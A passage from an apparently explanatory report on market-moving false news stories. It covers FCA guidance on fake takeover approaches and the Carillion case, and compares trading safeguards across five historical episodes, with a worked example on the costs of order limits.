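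The guidance is for brokers, so it doesn't directly cover a hedge fund that uses a model to trade. It is also written mainly for firms that build or explore their own agents, so it gives less help to a broker such as Robinhood, whose customers connect outside agents to their accounts.

The EU's AI Act currently adds few safeguards because, as ESMA notes, it doesn't class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. The EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. Firms must still be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, because RTS 6 requires their compliance staff to understand in general terms how the algorithms work.

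### Fake takeover approaches

The most specific recent advice on forgery is for companies. In April, the FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 62* (2026) warned that people were approaching small British companies with proposals designed to manipulate their share prices. Conventus Law's *UK* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Bird & Bird, describes two kinds of proposal. One is a fake takeover approach, which the supposed buyer leaks online or presses the company to announce. The other is an offer of funding in return for warrants, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The investors then promote the company with misleading advertising, use the warrants to buy shares and sell them at the inflated price.

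The FCA tells directors and advisers to find out who the investors are, confirm that the offer is genuine and look at their past deals before engaging further. Any of these checks would have exposed the fake bid for Touchstone in 2024. Griffon Partners didn't exist, so it had no past deals, and HSBC could have confirmed whether it wrote the bank letter. Lawyers also advise companies to verify documents independently and watch for unexplained rises in their share price.

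The bulletin leaves companies to decide how much checking is enough, and it doesn't resolve a problem of timing. Under Britain's Takeover Code, a company that has received an approach may have to make an announcement if rumours spread or its share price moves oddly. A forger can cause both by leaking news of the fake approach, which may leave the company very little time to check it. An announcement that names the supposed buyer and says the company hasn't been able to verify the offer would probably do less harm than one that only confirms an approach.

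The same bulletin discusses Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018 after publishing misleadingly positive results. The FCA fined three former directors a total of £609,400. It applied the "ought to have known" test from the Bloomberg case in France, judging by what a reasonable person in the same position should have realised. Carillion's directors had internal warnings, so their case is very different from that of a company deceived by a forger. Still, a board that announced a bid without checking that the bidder existed would have trouble passing the test.

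### Five false stories

The next table gives a judgement of how each safeguard would have affected the price in five of the best-documented cases. The entries for funds' controls assume that most of those trading on the story used them. "Shortened" means a smaller or briefer move, and "none" means no real effect.

| Safeguard | United, 2008 | AP tweet, 2013 | Vinci, 2016 | Tariff headline, 2025 | Tanker post, 2026 |
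|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved source list | None | None | None | Shortened | None |
| Second independent source | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened | Prevented |
| Date and novelty filter | Prevented, if it looked back six years | None | None | None | None |
| Ten-minute wait | Shortened | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened | None |
| Human sign-off | Shortened | Shortened | None | None | None |
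| Order limits and kill switch | None | None | None | None | None |
| Checks on a language model's output | None | None | None | None | None |
| Automatic pause, under today's American share rules | Shortened | None | Shortened | None | Does not cover oil futures |
| News halt | Shortened, but came after the low | None | Shortened, if called quickly | None | Does not cover oil futures |
| Trade cancellation | None; Nasdaq refused | None | None | None | None |

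A list of approved sources would not have stopped most of these stories, because they reached traders through sources any fund would approve: Bloomberg's service and the social media accounts of the Associated Press and a cabinet minister. It would have screened out the anonymous posts about tariffs, but only until CNBC repeated them. Part of the tariff rally began before the first known post, so no check on the headline could have prevented all of it.

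Human sign-off offers limited protection because people also believed most of these stories. A person might still have noticed the outdated share price in the United article, or waited a moment for a second report from the White House in 2013.

Checks on a language model's output would not have helped in any of the five cases, because none of them involved a language model. Such checks would matter for an error like the wrong date in Bloomberg's tariff summary.

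Order limits probably wouldn't have changed the prices much either, because in the United crash traders sold more often than usual but not in larger amounts. Limits reduce each fund's own loss when the news is false, but they can increase it when the news is true. For example, a fund holding 100,000 shares worth $12 each might be able to sell them all at $10 in the first minute after a report of bankruptcy, but a limit would let it sell only 20,000 at that price.

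| The report is | Without the limit | With the limit | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False; the fund buys back at $12 | Loses $200,000 | Loses $40,000 | Saves $160,000 |
| True; the rest sells at $2 | Receives $1,000,000 | Receives $360,000 | Costs $640,000 |

With these invented figures, the limit pays for itself only if at least four in five such reports are false, which is very unlikely for a professional news feed. A better reason for funds to keep order limits is that a faulty program can cause far larger losses than a false headline.

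Requiring a second independent source does best in the table, but it interferes most with ordinary trading. Most company news has no second source within seconds, because only the company knows its results. A fund that insisted on one would miss nearly every fast trade on earnings. The rule interferes much less with trades on claims that a second party could confirm, such as an explosion or a navy escort, and on releases that a program can look up on the company's own website.
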